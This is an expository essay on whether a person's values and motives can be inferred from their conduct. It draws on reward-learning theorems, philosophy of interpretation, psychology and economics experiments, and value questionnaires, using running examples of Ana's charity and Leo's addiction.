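An observer can sometimes tell them apart by changing the circumstances. Suppose the road closes, and Ana knows that whenever she sets out she will end up back at home. With r she stays in, because every attempt has a reward of −1. With the numbers for r′ in the table, she keeps setting out for the hospice, because setting out has a reward of 1 wherever it leads. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that rewards can be identified, up to a constant, from conduct in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) explains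 in general terms why combining evidence from several tasks reduces the ambiguity.

However, the closed road distinguishes the two Anas only if the second is rewarded for setting out. If she is rewarded for arriving, she also loses 1 when an attempt fails, so she stays at home like the first Ana. Ng and colleagues' result covers rewards for moving from one state to another, and with these rewards the best policy stays the same however the roads change. The observer therefore needs to assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads.

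Rawat and Rust also give a more extreme example. People don't always do the same thing in the same state, so these models often predict only the probability π(a|s) of each action a in state s. If an observer sets the reward for each action equal to log π(a|s), the model fits the person's conduct perfectly. According to this model, Ana finds it most rewarding to do whatever she usually does.

### People who fail to get what they want

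These models assume that people are good at getting what they want, apart from some randomness. But Leo's friends think he wants to be sober and keeps failing. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer about someone who may be irrational in unknown ways.

They assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy π, which covers every situation that could arise, so he would learn nothing more by watching the person longer. He wants to explain this policy with a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it represents all of the person's skill, bias and foolishness. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's conduct if p(R) = π.

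Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. So the observed policy does not rule out any reward function. The theorem also includes the claim that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition.

Suppose Ana's neighbour is ill, and she visits him instead of staying at home. Her visit fits at least three combinations of a reward function and a planner, which selects actions. In the first, the reward function R gives 1 to visiting and 0 to staying, and a greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Ana could be a compassionate woman who does what she wants. In the second, the reward function is −R, which gives −1 to visiting and 0 to staying, and an anti-greedy planner picks the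 action with the lowest reward. Ana could be a woman who hates comforting people and always does what she hates most. In the third, every action has reward 0, and an indifferent planner visits regardless of reward. Ana could be someone who wants nothing at all. The same construction works for any number of situations.

The last two descriptions are implausible, but Leo's friends face a real version of the same problem. His conduct could mean that he values heroin and is good at getting it, or that he values sobriety but is bad at staying sober. Seeing him in new circumstances would not settle which is true, because his policy already specifies what he would do in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, since whether Leo values sobriety is a question about Leo that someone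 could answer without knowing what he ought to do.

They also consider how badly things could go for someone who has to act on another person's behalf. Suppose that Ana has a stroke, and her brother has to decide whether to continue her payments to the hospice. The regret of a policy π is the difference between the most that she could get by her own reward function R and what she actually gets from π:

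Reg(π, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s).

Here V*_R(s) is the expected total reward from state s under the best policy, and V^π_R(s) is the expected total under π. For a single choice, the largest possible regret is 2, when he picks an option worth −1 to her over one worth 1. Whichever option he picks, there is a reward function for which he has made exactly this mistake. If he tosses a coin, his expected regret is at most 1, and no other method gives him a better guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy π

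max_R Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ max_{π′,R} Reg(π′, R)(s).

Whatever Ana's brother does, there is some reward function for which his regret is at least half of the worst possible. Knowing everything Ana ever did does not improve this bound, because every reward function is still compatible with her conduct. But the bound covers only the worst case. If he thinks it very unlikely that Ana spent her life doing what she hated, he can expect to do much better, though that belief did not come from her conduct alone.

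### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't dismiss the perverse Ana on those grounds. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Applying a compatible planner to its reward function gives the person's policy and takes only a few instructions, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent pairs each take only a few instructions more than the policy, so they are all close to as simple as a compatible pair can be. For any planner p there is also a planner −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. So if (p, R) is compatible with Ana's conduct, (−p, −R) is too, and it is longer by only a couple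 of minus signs.

This part of the argument is not completely formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible account of Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their proofs to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation and finding a maximum are short, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is well above the minimum length. One reason they give is that a sensible account of a human being would have to include a great deal about bias. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect in each person and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for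 wine. They also point out that judgements about what is irrational differ between cultures, and that one person's judgements may change.

These are weak reasons for the conjecture. The sensible account may be very complicated, but so is a full description of what a human being would do in every situation. Perhaps the shortest way to give that description is to say what Ana wants and how she thinks. If so, the sensible pair would be among the shortest, since the other pairs would have to contain the same information to produce her policy. Physicists could similarly put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and have laws of nature that do nothing, but few of them worry about this.

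But the objection does not rule out the explanation with two minus signs. A program that searches for the highest reward is about as long as one that searches for the lowest, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the Ana who likes comforting people to the Ana who hates it. Physicists can ignore two minus signs that cancel, because their predictions come out the same, but the signs matter to someone who wants to know what Ana values. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered penalising programs that take a long time to run, and found that this doesn't solve the problem either.

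### Assuming how people make mistakes

Researchers can identify rewards if they assume enough about the planner. Many assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often but sometimes make random mistakes. This assumption works badly for Leo, who makes the same mistake most days. An observer who assumed his mistakes were random would soon conclude that he wanted heroin.

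In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman instead modelled particular biases and inferred them together with the person's preferences. One was hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over a short delay and then more slowly. Suppose Leo divides the value of anything by 1 plus the number of hours he has to wait for it. A dose of a drug is worth 4 to him, and a sober evening, which would begin an hour after the dose, is worth 6. When he can have the dose at once, it counts for 4 and the evening for 6/2 = 3, so he takes it. Five hours earlier, the dose counted for 4/6 and the evening for 6/7, so he preferred the evening. Leo might take a long way home to avoid his dealer's street, and still give in whenever he found himself there. An observer who sees both the detours and the lapses can infer that he values the evening more.

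This is much better than calling every lapse a preference, and it is close to how Leo's friends reason. But the observer has assumed that waiting distorts Leo's choices in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a man who values the dose more would make the same detours and have the same lapses under some other planner.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them in advance. They still had to assume either that the person was close to noisily rational, or that the observer already knew what the person wanted in some tasks and could study the person's mistakes in those tasks.

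Similar assumptions matter even when people compare two courses of action. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but has not hit it. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. If people compare clips by adding up the rewards in each, they should prefer the first, because nothing bad has happened in it. If they judge how far each clip departs from the best possible driving, they should prefer the second. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of the second kind identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, and that comparisons of the first kind can fail to do so. The second model also predicted people's preferences better in a simple game. But the researchers could check the models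 against a known answer because they had set the game's rewards themselves, and nobody has such an answer for Ana's compassion.

Rawat and Rust describe the assumptions that economists rely on. These may include rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and a known discount factor. Economists may also assume that the reward function has a known form with only a few unknown numbers, or that every state has one action whose reward is known. For readers of a serialised novel, that action might be to stop reading, and researchers can set its reward at 0. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the data perfectly but give the wrong rewards.

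In some settings the assumptions are easy to accept. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that winning a game was worth 1 to the server and losing it 0. This assumption, along with some restrictions on what the players might believe, let them infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They concluded that mistaken beliefs made the players serve less well than they could have. The study deals with the problem in Ana's bet by fixing what people want and working out what they believe. Its assumption about rewards is reasonable for professionals, who play to win, but might not hold for a father playing his young daughter.

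A much larger example is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which inferred what travellers want from a route and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. According to Rawat and Rust, the researchers used 110 million trips, in which travellers traded off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Most people are competent at getting across town, so it does little harm to assume that they usually take routes they like. A recommended route may also suit a driver whether she likes the scenery or dislikes the motorway. With values such as compassion, it is harder to assume that people are competent, and their reasons for acting matter more.

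Rawat and Rust accept that such assumptions are often hard to verify, and note that few researchers have adapted these methods to people who don't optimise. They also point to some successes in field experiments, where models fitted to one group accurately predicted what another group would do under a new policy. This is evidence that the models capture something stable, but it cannot show that the rewards in them are right, because any other pair that gives the same complete policy makes the same predictions.

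### Charity towards Karl

Donald Davidson and David Lewis thought that some assumptions about rationality are part of what it means to have a mind, so an interpreter need not defend them as guesses about a particular person. Suppose a traveller hears someone use the same unfamiliar word whenever it rains. The speaker may mean rain and be right, or mean sunshine and be wrong every time. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that an interpreter who starts without detailed knowledge of someone's beliefs has to work out the beliefs and the meanings together, and he compared this with decision theory. The interpreter begins with a principle of charity, assuming that speakers are mostly right and consistent. Davidson thought that someone nobody could interpret this way would have no beliefs.

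Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, asked how to work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from the physical facts about him. One of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour rational. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it a sensible thing to do. Another is that Karl should believe and desire what we would have believed and desired if we had led his life. The Ana who hates comforting people and always does it violates both principles, so Lewis could reject this description of her without further observations.

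The two principles conflict over Leo. His behaviour looks most rational if he desires heroin above everything else, but most of us think that in his place we would want to be free of it. Lewis would have to decide how much weight to give each principle. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl is not the only one of his kind. So an interpreter might understand Leo better by also looking at how cravings and resolutions work in other people.

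Charity also biases interpretation. An interpreter who assumed that a hermit wanted what everyone wants might conclude that he wanted a comfortable bed and was bad at finding one. An interpreter who looked only for desires that made the hermit's conduct rational would never find that he had failed to live up to his own values. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a tradition, beginning with W. V. Quine, according to which there is never a single correct interpretation of what someone means and believes. Charity may therefore rule out the absurd accounts of Ana and still leave several reasonable accounts of Leo.

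### Is there anything left to find out?

A behaviourist who makes the constitutive claim can accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and deny that it matters, because someone who knows Ana's whole policy already knows her values. The three pairs would then be different ways of writing down one fact, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. The theorem cannot refute this view, because it shows only that the policy does not determine anything beyond itself. It is a much bigger problem for someone who makes only the evidential claim, because they have to admit that conduct, the only evidence, can't show whether Ana likes or hates comforting people.

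The constitutive behaviourist has a different difficulty. Leo's friends think that valuing sobriety and failing differs from valuing heroin and succeeding. If Leo's policy is the only fact, the behaviourist can describe the doses, the detours and the clinic appointments, but can't add that the doses are the failures. The behaviourist might say that it is neither simply true nor simply false that Leo values sobriety, as Schwitzgebel says of Alfred's gratitude. Or the behaviourist might adopt a rule for which parts of the pattern count, such as that people value whatever they pursue flexibly and would protect from their own impulses.

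Such a rule may be part of what people already mean by "value". Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. They infer that people share assumptions not learned from observation, which they call normative assumptions. A behaviourist can accept these as part of the definition of "value", which brings him close to Davidson and Lewis, but he is then no longer identifying Ana's values from her conduct alone.

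How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong contrasts two reasons for treating something as having preferences. Daniel Dennett's reason was to predict what it will do, and any compatible pair is good enough for that. The other reason is to act on its preferences, as Ana's brother does when he tries to do what she would have wanted. He would make a terrible mistake if he chose the pair with the opposite sign.

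### Looking inside the brain

Two people with the same policy could still have different values and beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and have judged from the odds that he doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does.

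If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The first seems to want money and the second seems to want Bob to win. But the observer can tell this only because the programmer gave the variables helpful names, such as one for her probability of winning, and neurons have no such labels. On the AI Alignment Forum, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it would not unless one could also work out a person's beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

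Lewis had already allowed for this. The physical facts about Karl include facts about "all of Karl's material parts", and about what causes what among them. An interpreter who knows these facts knows everything that even the best possible brain scan could show, but Lewis thought the interpreter would still need the principle of charity.

A scan could still rule out some of the hypotheses that conduct leaves open. If it showed that Ana pictures how her neighbour will feel before she decides to visit, and that this affects her decision, she would not be an indifferent planner. A functionalist could also rule out the hypothesis that she hates other people's comfort but always acts against that hatred. On a functionalist account, a state that makes her seek other people's comfort, notice when she has failed, and try again is a desire for their comfort. This argument works only if functionalism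 is correct.

Even a perfect brain scan would not by itself settle whether Leo's craving is one of his values. If Holton and Berridge's account of addiction is right, the scan might show one process that produces the craving and another that he uses when he thinks about his future. That would explain why he takes detours on some days and gives in on others. But to conclude that the craving is not one of his values, an observer would already have to believe that a value is something like a judgement.

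## How can a motive be inferred from an action?

Neighbours, juries and parents infer motives all the time, even though the same conduct always fits several sets of goals. They assume that people pursue what they want with ordinary competence, then ask which motive would have led to this act in these circumstances. Motives also matter for identifying values, because a gift from Ana is evidence that she values compassion if she gives it out of compassion, but not if she gives it to impress her sister.

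### Changing one circumstance at a time

Ana might give her 50 pounds a month out of compassion, for her reputation, from guilt about her father, from habit, or for the tax relief. Her bank statements would look the same in each case, but they would start to differ if her circumstances changed.

| If Ana gave only because of | she should stop when |
|---|---|
| compassion | the hospice inherits a fortune and no longer needs her money |
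| reputation | nobody can find out whether she gives |
| guilt | she forgives herself for visiting her father so seldom |
| habit | her bank cancels the payments and she has to set them up again |
| tax relief | the government abolishes it |

Suppose the hospice has always printed its donors' names and now stops. If Ana then cancels her payments, and nothing else has changed, that suggests she was giving partly for her reputation. If she carries on, she didn't need that audience to keep giving. The test only works if she knows that the list has gone. Even then, she may have wanted her name on the list out of compassion, because it encouraged her neighbours to give. An observer could check this by seeing whether she gives to an appeal where people would see her gift too late to add their own.

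Mixed motives are harder to separate. Suppose the hospice accepts only monthly gifts of exactly 50 pounds. Ana would give up to 30 pounds a month out of compassion alone, and the same for her reputation alone. Together, the two motives make her willing to give up to 60, so she gives the 50. If the hospice stops printing names, she stops giving, and an observer may conclude that she only cared about her reputation. If it inherits a fortune instead, she also stops, and another observer may conclude that she gave purely out of compassion. Both observers would be wrong, because neither motive was enough without the other.

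Suppose that either motive alone would make Ana willing to give 60 pounds. She will go on paying if either disappears, so someone who removed them one at a time might decide that neither mattered. He would have to remove both to see her stop. He could learn more by letting her choose the amount, since her gift should then fall from 120 pounds to 60 when the list disappears. But this works only if the effects of her motives add together, and they may not. With five possible motives, each present or absent, there are 32 combinations to test, all within Ana's lifetime.

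Experimenters avoid this problem by putting different people in different circumstances. They can then estimate how much a motive matters in a group, but they often learn much less about any one member.

### Taking Elaine's place

Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, so people may help just to relieve their own distress. In 1981 Daniel Batson and four colleagues tried to separate this motive from a wish to help the sufferer for her own sake. They reasoned that people who only want relief will leave when leaving is easier than helping. People who want the other person's suffering to end gain nothing by leaving, since it will continue after they go.

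In their first experiment, 44 women studying psychology each watched what they thought was a live broadcast of a student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. It was a videotape, and Elaine was acting. She appeared to find the shocks very hard to bear, and the experimenter asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place. The researchers had told half of the women that they only had to watch the first two rounds, and the other half that they had to watch them all. To vary how much the women felt for Elaine, the researchers had also given each woman a questionnaire that made Elaine's interests and values look either very similar to the woman's own or very different.

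There were 11 women in each of the four groups. When Elaine seemed different from them, 2 of the 11 who could leave offered to take her place, compared with 7 of the 11 who had to stay. When she seemed similar, 10 of those who could leave offered, and 9 of those who had to stay. Being able to leave therefore made a large difference only to the women who had less reason to identify with Elaine.

This is good evidence that the women who resembled Elaine weren't helping just to get away from an unpleasant sight. But they might have had other selfish reasons. A woman who could leave the room might still help to avoid feeling guilty afterwards, or to avoid being troubled by the memory of Elaine. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested the second possibility by varying whether people expected to forget about a person in need, and found that those who felt empathy helped even when they expected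 to forget. Robert Cialdini and colleagues raised a different objection in 1997, suggesting that people help those they feel close to because they see something of themselves in those people. Batson's first experiment can't rule this out, because he and his colleagues used similarity to produce the empathy.

The psychologists Lise and Michael Wallach titled a 1991 paper "Why altruism, even though it exists, cannot be demonstrated by social psychological experiments". That seems too pessimistic if "demonstrated" has its usual meaning in psychology. Each experiment can count against one selfish motive, and altruism becomes more plausible as more selfish explanations fail. Batson and Shaw (1991) argued in *Evidence for Altruism* that empathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the other person. They were not claiming that all help is altruistic, since their subtitle refers to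 "a pluralism of prosocial motives".

The experiment also cannot show which of the women were altruists. Seven of those who had to watch an Elaine presented as unlike them offered to take her place. Judging by the group who could leave, about two of the seven would have offered even if they had been free to go, but we cannot tell which two.

### Paying to leave unnoticed

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, found a way to learn more about individuals using the dictator game. In this game, one person, the dictator, divides some money with a stranger, who has to accept whatever share the dictator offers. The players are anonymous and play only once, so the dictator has nothing to gain by being generous. Dictators still give away 20 to 30 per cent on average, which many economists had explained by supposing that dictators like fair outcomes.

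In the first study, 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University, called dictators, each decided how to divide 10 dollars between themselves and a receiver. Before telling the receivers anything, the researchers offered each dictator the option of leaving with 9 dollars, in which case the receiver would get nothing and never hear about the game. Nobody who cared only about how much money each person got should have accepted, because a dictator could keep all 10 dollars by playing, or keep 9 and give the receiver 1. Yet 11 of the 40 took the 9 dollars, and 9 of those 11 had just decided to give the receiver something.

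They might have left because they disliked having to choose, or because someone had offered them a way out. The second study tested these explanations by changing what the receiver would know. In the ordinary game, 9 of 21 dictators left. In a private version, the receiver would never learn that anyone had made a choice, and would get any gift as an extra payment with a note thanking him for his time. Only 1 of 24 dictators left. Both versions offered the same choice and the same way out, so the receiver's knowledge must have made the difference.

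Dana and colleagues suggest a simple model of what the dictators wanted. If a dictator has X dollars, gives away m, and thinks the receiver expects μ, her utility is

U = X − m − α|μ − m|,

where α measures how much she minds departing from what he expects. Suppose she has 10 dollars and thinks he expects 5. If α is 2, keeping everything gives her 10 − 2 × 5 = 0 and giving 5 gives her 5, so she gives half. If α is 1/2, keeping everything gives her 7.5, which is better than the 5 she would get from sharing equally, so she gives nothing. But leaving is worth 9 to both women, because a receiver who knows nothing expects nothing. One looks generous and the other selfish, though they differ only in how much they mind what a stranger expects.

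The model doesn't explain why dictators mind. A dictator may dread being thought selfish or may not want to disappoint the receiver. Not wanting to disappoint him is a kind of concern for him, even though acting on it leaves him a few dollars poorer. The results are also consistent with real generosity. Of the 43 dictators who meant to give something in the ordinary game, 26 stayed and gave it. More than half of those in the private game also gave, though nobody would have known if they hadn't. Their average gift was 1.79 dollars, compared with 2.67 in the ordinary game, but with so few players the difference could easily be due to chance.

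Other researchers, including Tomas Broberg and colleagues in 2007 and Edward Lazear and colleagues in 2012, have also found people who share when asked but would rather avoid the situation. In an older study by Samuel Gaertner (1973), a caller whose accent suggested that he was Black rang white liberals and conservatives, apparently by mistake. He said he had used his last dime and asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals who heard the request helped more often than conservatives who heard it, but liberals were also more likely to hang up before he could ask. Someone who knew only how many people had helped after hearing the request would have overestimated how much the liberals cared about stranded motorists.

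### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid finding out whether anyone needs their generosity. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave dictators a choice between two actions. In the ordinary version, action A paid the dictator 6 dollars and the receiver 1, and action B paid them 5 dollars each. Fourteen of the 19 dictators chose B.

Another 32 dictators played a version in which a coin toss had decided whether the receiver's payments stayed as before or were swapped, so that A gave him 5 dollars and B gave him 1. The dictators could click a button to find out which, at no cost. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 44 per cent of them didn't click, and that 86 per cent of these chose A. When the payments were the same as in the ordinary version, 37 per cent of the dictators chose B, compared with 74 per cent in the ordinary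 version.

A dictator who hasn't clicked has little reason to choose B. Either action gives the receiver 3 dollars on average, and A pays the dictator a dollar more. But anyone who would choose B in the ordinary game has a good reason to click, since clicking is free and lets her choose the division she prefers. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with theories on which people care only about how the money is divided. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

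That conclusion combines several motives. In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) complain that the original study didn't distinguish how people look to others from how they look to themselves. They propose separate tests for damage to one's image, perceived norms and anticipated guilt. Spiekermann mentions another explanation, developed with Arne Weiss, that some people may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. If so, their preference for fairness isn't an illusion, but their idea of what fairness requires is conveniently narrow.

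Some dictators may also have stayed ignorant just to avoid the effort of clicking. In a comment on *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) had dictators open one of two folders instead, labelled to show whether it would reveal the receiver's payments. Staying ignorant now took as much effort as finding out, and even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what. Of the dictators who had to decide whether to look, 53 per cent chose ignorance. The share of fair choices fell from 78 per cent in the ordinary game to 22 per cent in the version with folders. The experiment had only 54 students, including the receivers, so these percentages are rough.

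Much larger samples give similar figures. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined results from 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided the information and that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, found that 1,492 of 3,332 people stayed ignorant across 14 studies that used the original game or a close variant. But the rate varied from 16 to 73 per cent across studies, partly for reasons that had little to do with morality. Far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose ignorance, and fewer still when the game would reveal the payments unless they objected.

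Grossman and Hua think inattention may explain a sizeable share of the cases. They don't think inertia explains all of them, because people readily click when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice. The finding has replicated well, though some experiments in Norway and some involving donations found no effect. A few people even avoid the information to make sure they stay generous. So an observer who sees one person fail to click can't yet say why.

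A selfish motive can also change what someone sincerely thinks is fair. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow (2000) in which pairs of people stuffed the same number of envelopes for different, openly arbitrary rates of pay. One of each pair then divided their joint earnings. The dividers, who always had the higher rate, kept 59 per cent on average. Konow next asked them to divide money between two strangers with the same unequal rates. They had nothing to gain, but they still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. People who had only ever divided money between strangers split it equally. Spiekermann concedes that the dividers may have identified with the better-paid stranger. But if they had come to believe their own excuse that a higher rate justified a larger share, the selfish motive was still affecting their choices after they had nothing to gain, and an observer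 who saw only the second division would have missed it.

### The Castro essays

Outside the laboratory, observers usually see an act once, in one set of circumstances, and have to guess how much of it the circumstances explain. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested how well people do this. In one of their three experiments, 51 students at Duke University read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader. According to Carleton College's teaching summary, *Jones & Harris (1967)*, some students believed the writer had chosen the side, and others believed an instructor had assigned it. All of them then estimated what the writer really thought of Castro.

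Readers rated each writer's attitude to Castro on a scale from 10 to 70, where higher numbers meant more favourable. Readers who thought the writers had chosen their side put the writer of the favourable essay at about 60 and the writer of the hostile one at about 17. Readers who knew that an instructor had assigned the side still put the two at about 44 and 23. The gap was about half as large, so they had allowed for the assignment, but not enough. Correspondence bias is psychologists' name for this tendency to explain acts by character. It could easily mislead a colleague who saw Ana on a charity walk that her employer had made compulsory.

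If everyone has to argue the side the instructor assigns, supporters and opponents of Castro are equally likely to produce a favourable essay, so the side an essay takes is no evidence of what its writer thinks. How persuasive the essay is might be evidence, though. Suppose a supporter would write something this persuasive 60 per cent of the time, and an opponent 30 per cent. A reader who initially gave the writer a 20 per cent chance of being a supporter should then raise it to 33 per cent. Some of what looks like bias may therefore be a reasonable inference from the essay's persuasiveness, so experimenters have to vary persuasiveness as well as the writer's freedom to choose a side.

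FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in a register of replications, records that a large international project in 2018 replicated a later experiment of this kind. Readers again inferred a writer's attitude partly from an essay written under constraint. Daniel Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull found in 1988 that observers are worse at allowing for the situation when they are busy. They showed people a silent film of an anxious-looking woman. Some were told that she was discussing embarrassing topics, which would explain her nerves, and they judged her a less anxious person than did those who were told the topics were dull. But observers who also had to memorise the list of topics made no such allowance, even when the topics they were memorising explained her nerves. The researchers concluded that people first infer a trait from what someone does and then correct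 for the situation, and that the correction takes effort.

### Working backwards from effort

Observers do better when they can see what an act cost. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues gave the name "naive utility calculus" to a theory of how people, including small children, interpret what others do. According to the theory, an observer assumes that people choose whatever action gives them the most utility, where

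utility = reward − cost,

and works backwards from the action to the rewards and costs that would explain it.

Suppose Ana has a free afternoon and two sick friends. Tom lives 2 minutes away and Ruth lives 40 minutes away, up a steep hill. Ana can visit only one of them, and she visits Ruth. If we measure reward in minutes of walking that Ana would put up with, and write R for the reward of each visit, her choice means that

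R(Ruth) − 40 > R(Tom) − 2,

so seeing Ruth is worth at least 38 minutes more to her than seeing Tom. If she had visited Tom, it would have shown only that she didn't prefer Ruth by more than 38 minutes, and she might still have preferred Ruth. This is why people learn more from a costly choice than from a convenient one. A refusal can be informative too. If Ana goes to see Ruth when the walk takes 40 minutes, but stays at home when snow makes it 90, the visit is worth somewhere between 40 and 90 minutes to her, assuming that staying at home is worth nothing.

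The observer also has to know how much of a burden the walk is for Ana. If she loves hills, her visit is much weaker evidence that she cares about Ruth. He might check whether she climbs the same hill when nobody at the top is ill.

Children seem to reason like this very early. In 2017 Shari Liu and colleagues showed ten-month-old babies a cartoon figure that would cross a higher barrier to reach one companion than to reach another. The babies looked longer when the figure later chose the companion it had made less effort for, which suggests they hadn't expected that choice. In another study, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed toddlers two people who both refused to help, one of whom was better at the task. The toddlers tended to think the less competent one was nicer, presumably because helping would have taken that person more effort.

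The size of the calculated reward shows how much the visit matters to Ana, but not why. She might climb the hill because she is sorry for Ruth, or because Ruth is rich and is about to make her will. To find out, an observer has to change the circumstances again, for example by seeing whether Ana still goes after Ruth has signed the will. The calculation can also go wrong with people like Leo, who will cross the city in the rain for heroin, unless the observer allows for biases such as his impatience.

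Researchers can't easily tell how often ordinary observers get motives right, because they need something to compare the observers' guesses with. *Considerations of Mutual Exchange in Prosocial Decision-Making* reports an experiment on helping in which players' estimates of another player's motives closely followed their own motives. That may be sensible when they know nothing else about the other player, but it means that a generous person and a selfish one could watch Ana give the same 50 pounds and come to opposite conclusions. People also learn little from their mistakes. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* points out that those who misread someone's thoughts and feelings often never find out, because they seldom say what they have inferred. It also notes that piecing together another person's thoughts from indirect cues is hard work and much less efficient than asking.

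## Can people's own reports fill the gap that conduct leaves?

Leo's conduct fits both a man who values heroin and a man who values sobriety but keeps failing. The obvious way to find out which he is would be to ask him. Psychologists who study values nearly always ask, usually with a questionnaire. Asking works only if people know what their values are and are willing to say.

### Ranking and rating

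Around 1970 the American psychologist Milton Rokeach gave people two lists of 18 values each. One contained goals in life, such as equality and inner harmony, and the other contained ways of behaving, such as being honest or ambitious. People ranked the values in each list by how important they were to them. This meant that nobody could rate everything as equally important, but someone who cared equally about honesty and forgiveness still had to rank one above the other.

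Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, asked people to rate values instead. He defined values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives (quoted in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*), and sorted them into ten kinds. Ana's compassion would mostly come under benevolence, which on the Common Cause Foundation's *Values Map* (2023) includes being helpful, honest, loyal and forgiving.

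One of Schwartz's questionnaires describes people and asks how much each is like the respondent, without ever mentioning values. One description begins, "It's very important to her to help the people around her." The six answers run from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Some respondents say that nearly everyone described is like them, so researchers usually subtract each respondent's average score from their score for each value. If Ana scores 5.5 out of 6 for benevolence and averages 4.5 overall, her adjusted score is 1. If her sister scores 5.5 for everything, her sister's adjusted score is 0. The adjusted scores show that benevolence has a higher priority for Ana than for her sister, but her sister may care about it just as much.

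Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition and conformity (which share a segment), benevolence, and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Neighbouring values serve similar goals, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of going to church, which might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. People who rate one value highly should therefore tend to rate its neighbours highly and its opposites lower. Schwartz found roughly this pattern in 20 countries.

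Random answers would not produce such a pattern. But people could produce it without living by their answers, because anyone who understands the words knows that a love of adventure fits badly with a love of safety.

### Comparing answers with conduct

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, examined how people's values relate to everyday acts that express them. The relation was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

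Benevolence is thus among the values that predict conduct worst, yet people rate it as the most important, according to a comparison of more than 56 countries described in *The perception of family, city and country values is often biased* (2018). Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure explains this mismatch, which might otherwise look like self-flattery. When a colleague leaves, everyone in the office signs the card, including those who don't care about her. But few people feel pressure to go skydiving, so those who do it probably like excitement.

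A weak correlation therefore doesn't show that the reports are false. If everyone in a village valued kindness equally, and some acted more kindly only because they had more free time, how kindly people acted would be unrelated to how much they valued kindness. Yet everyone who claimed to value it would be telling the truth. Social pressure is more of a problem for an observer who relies on conduct, since signing a card under social pressure is very weak evidence of kindness.

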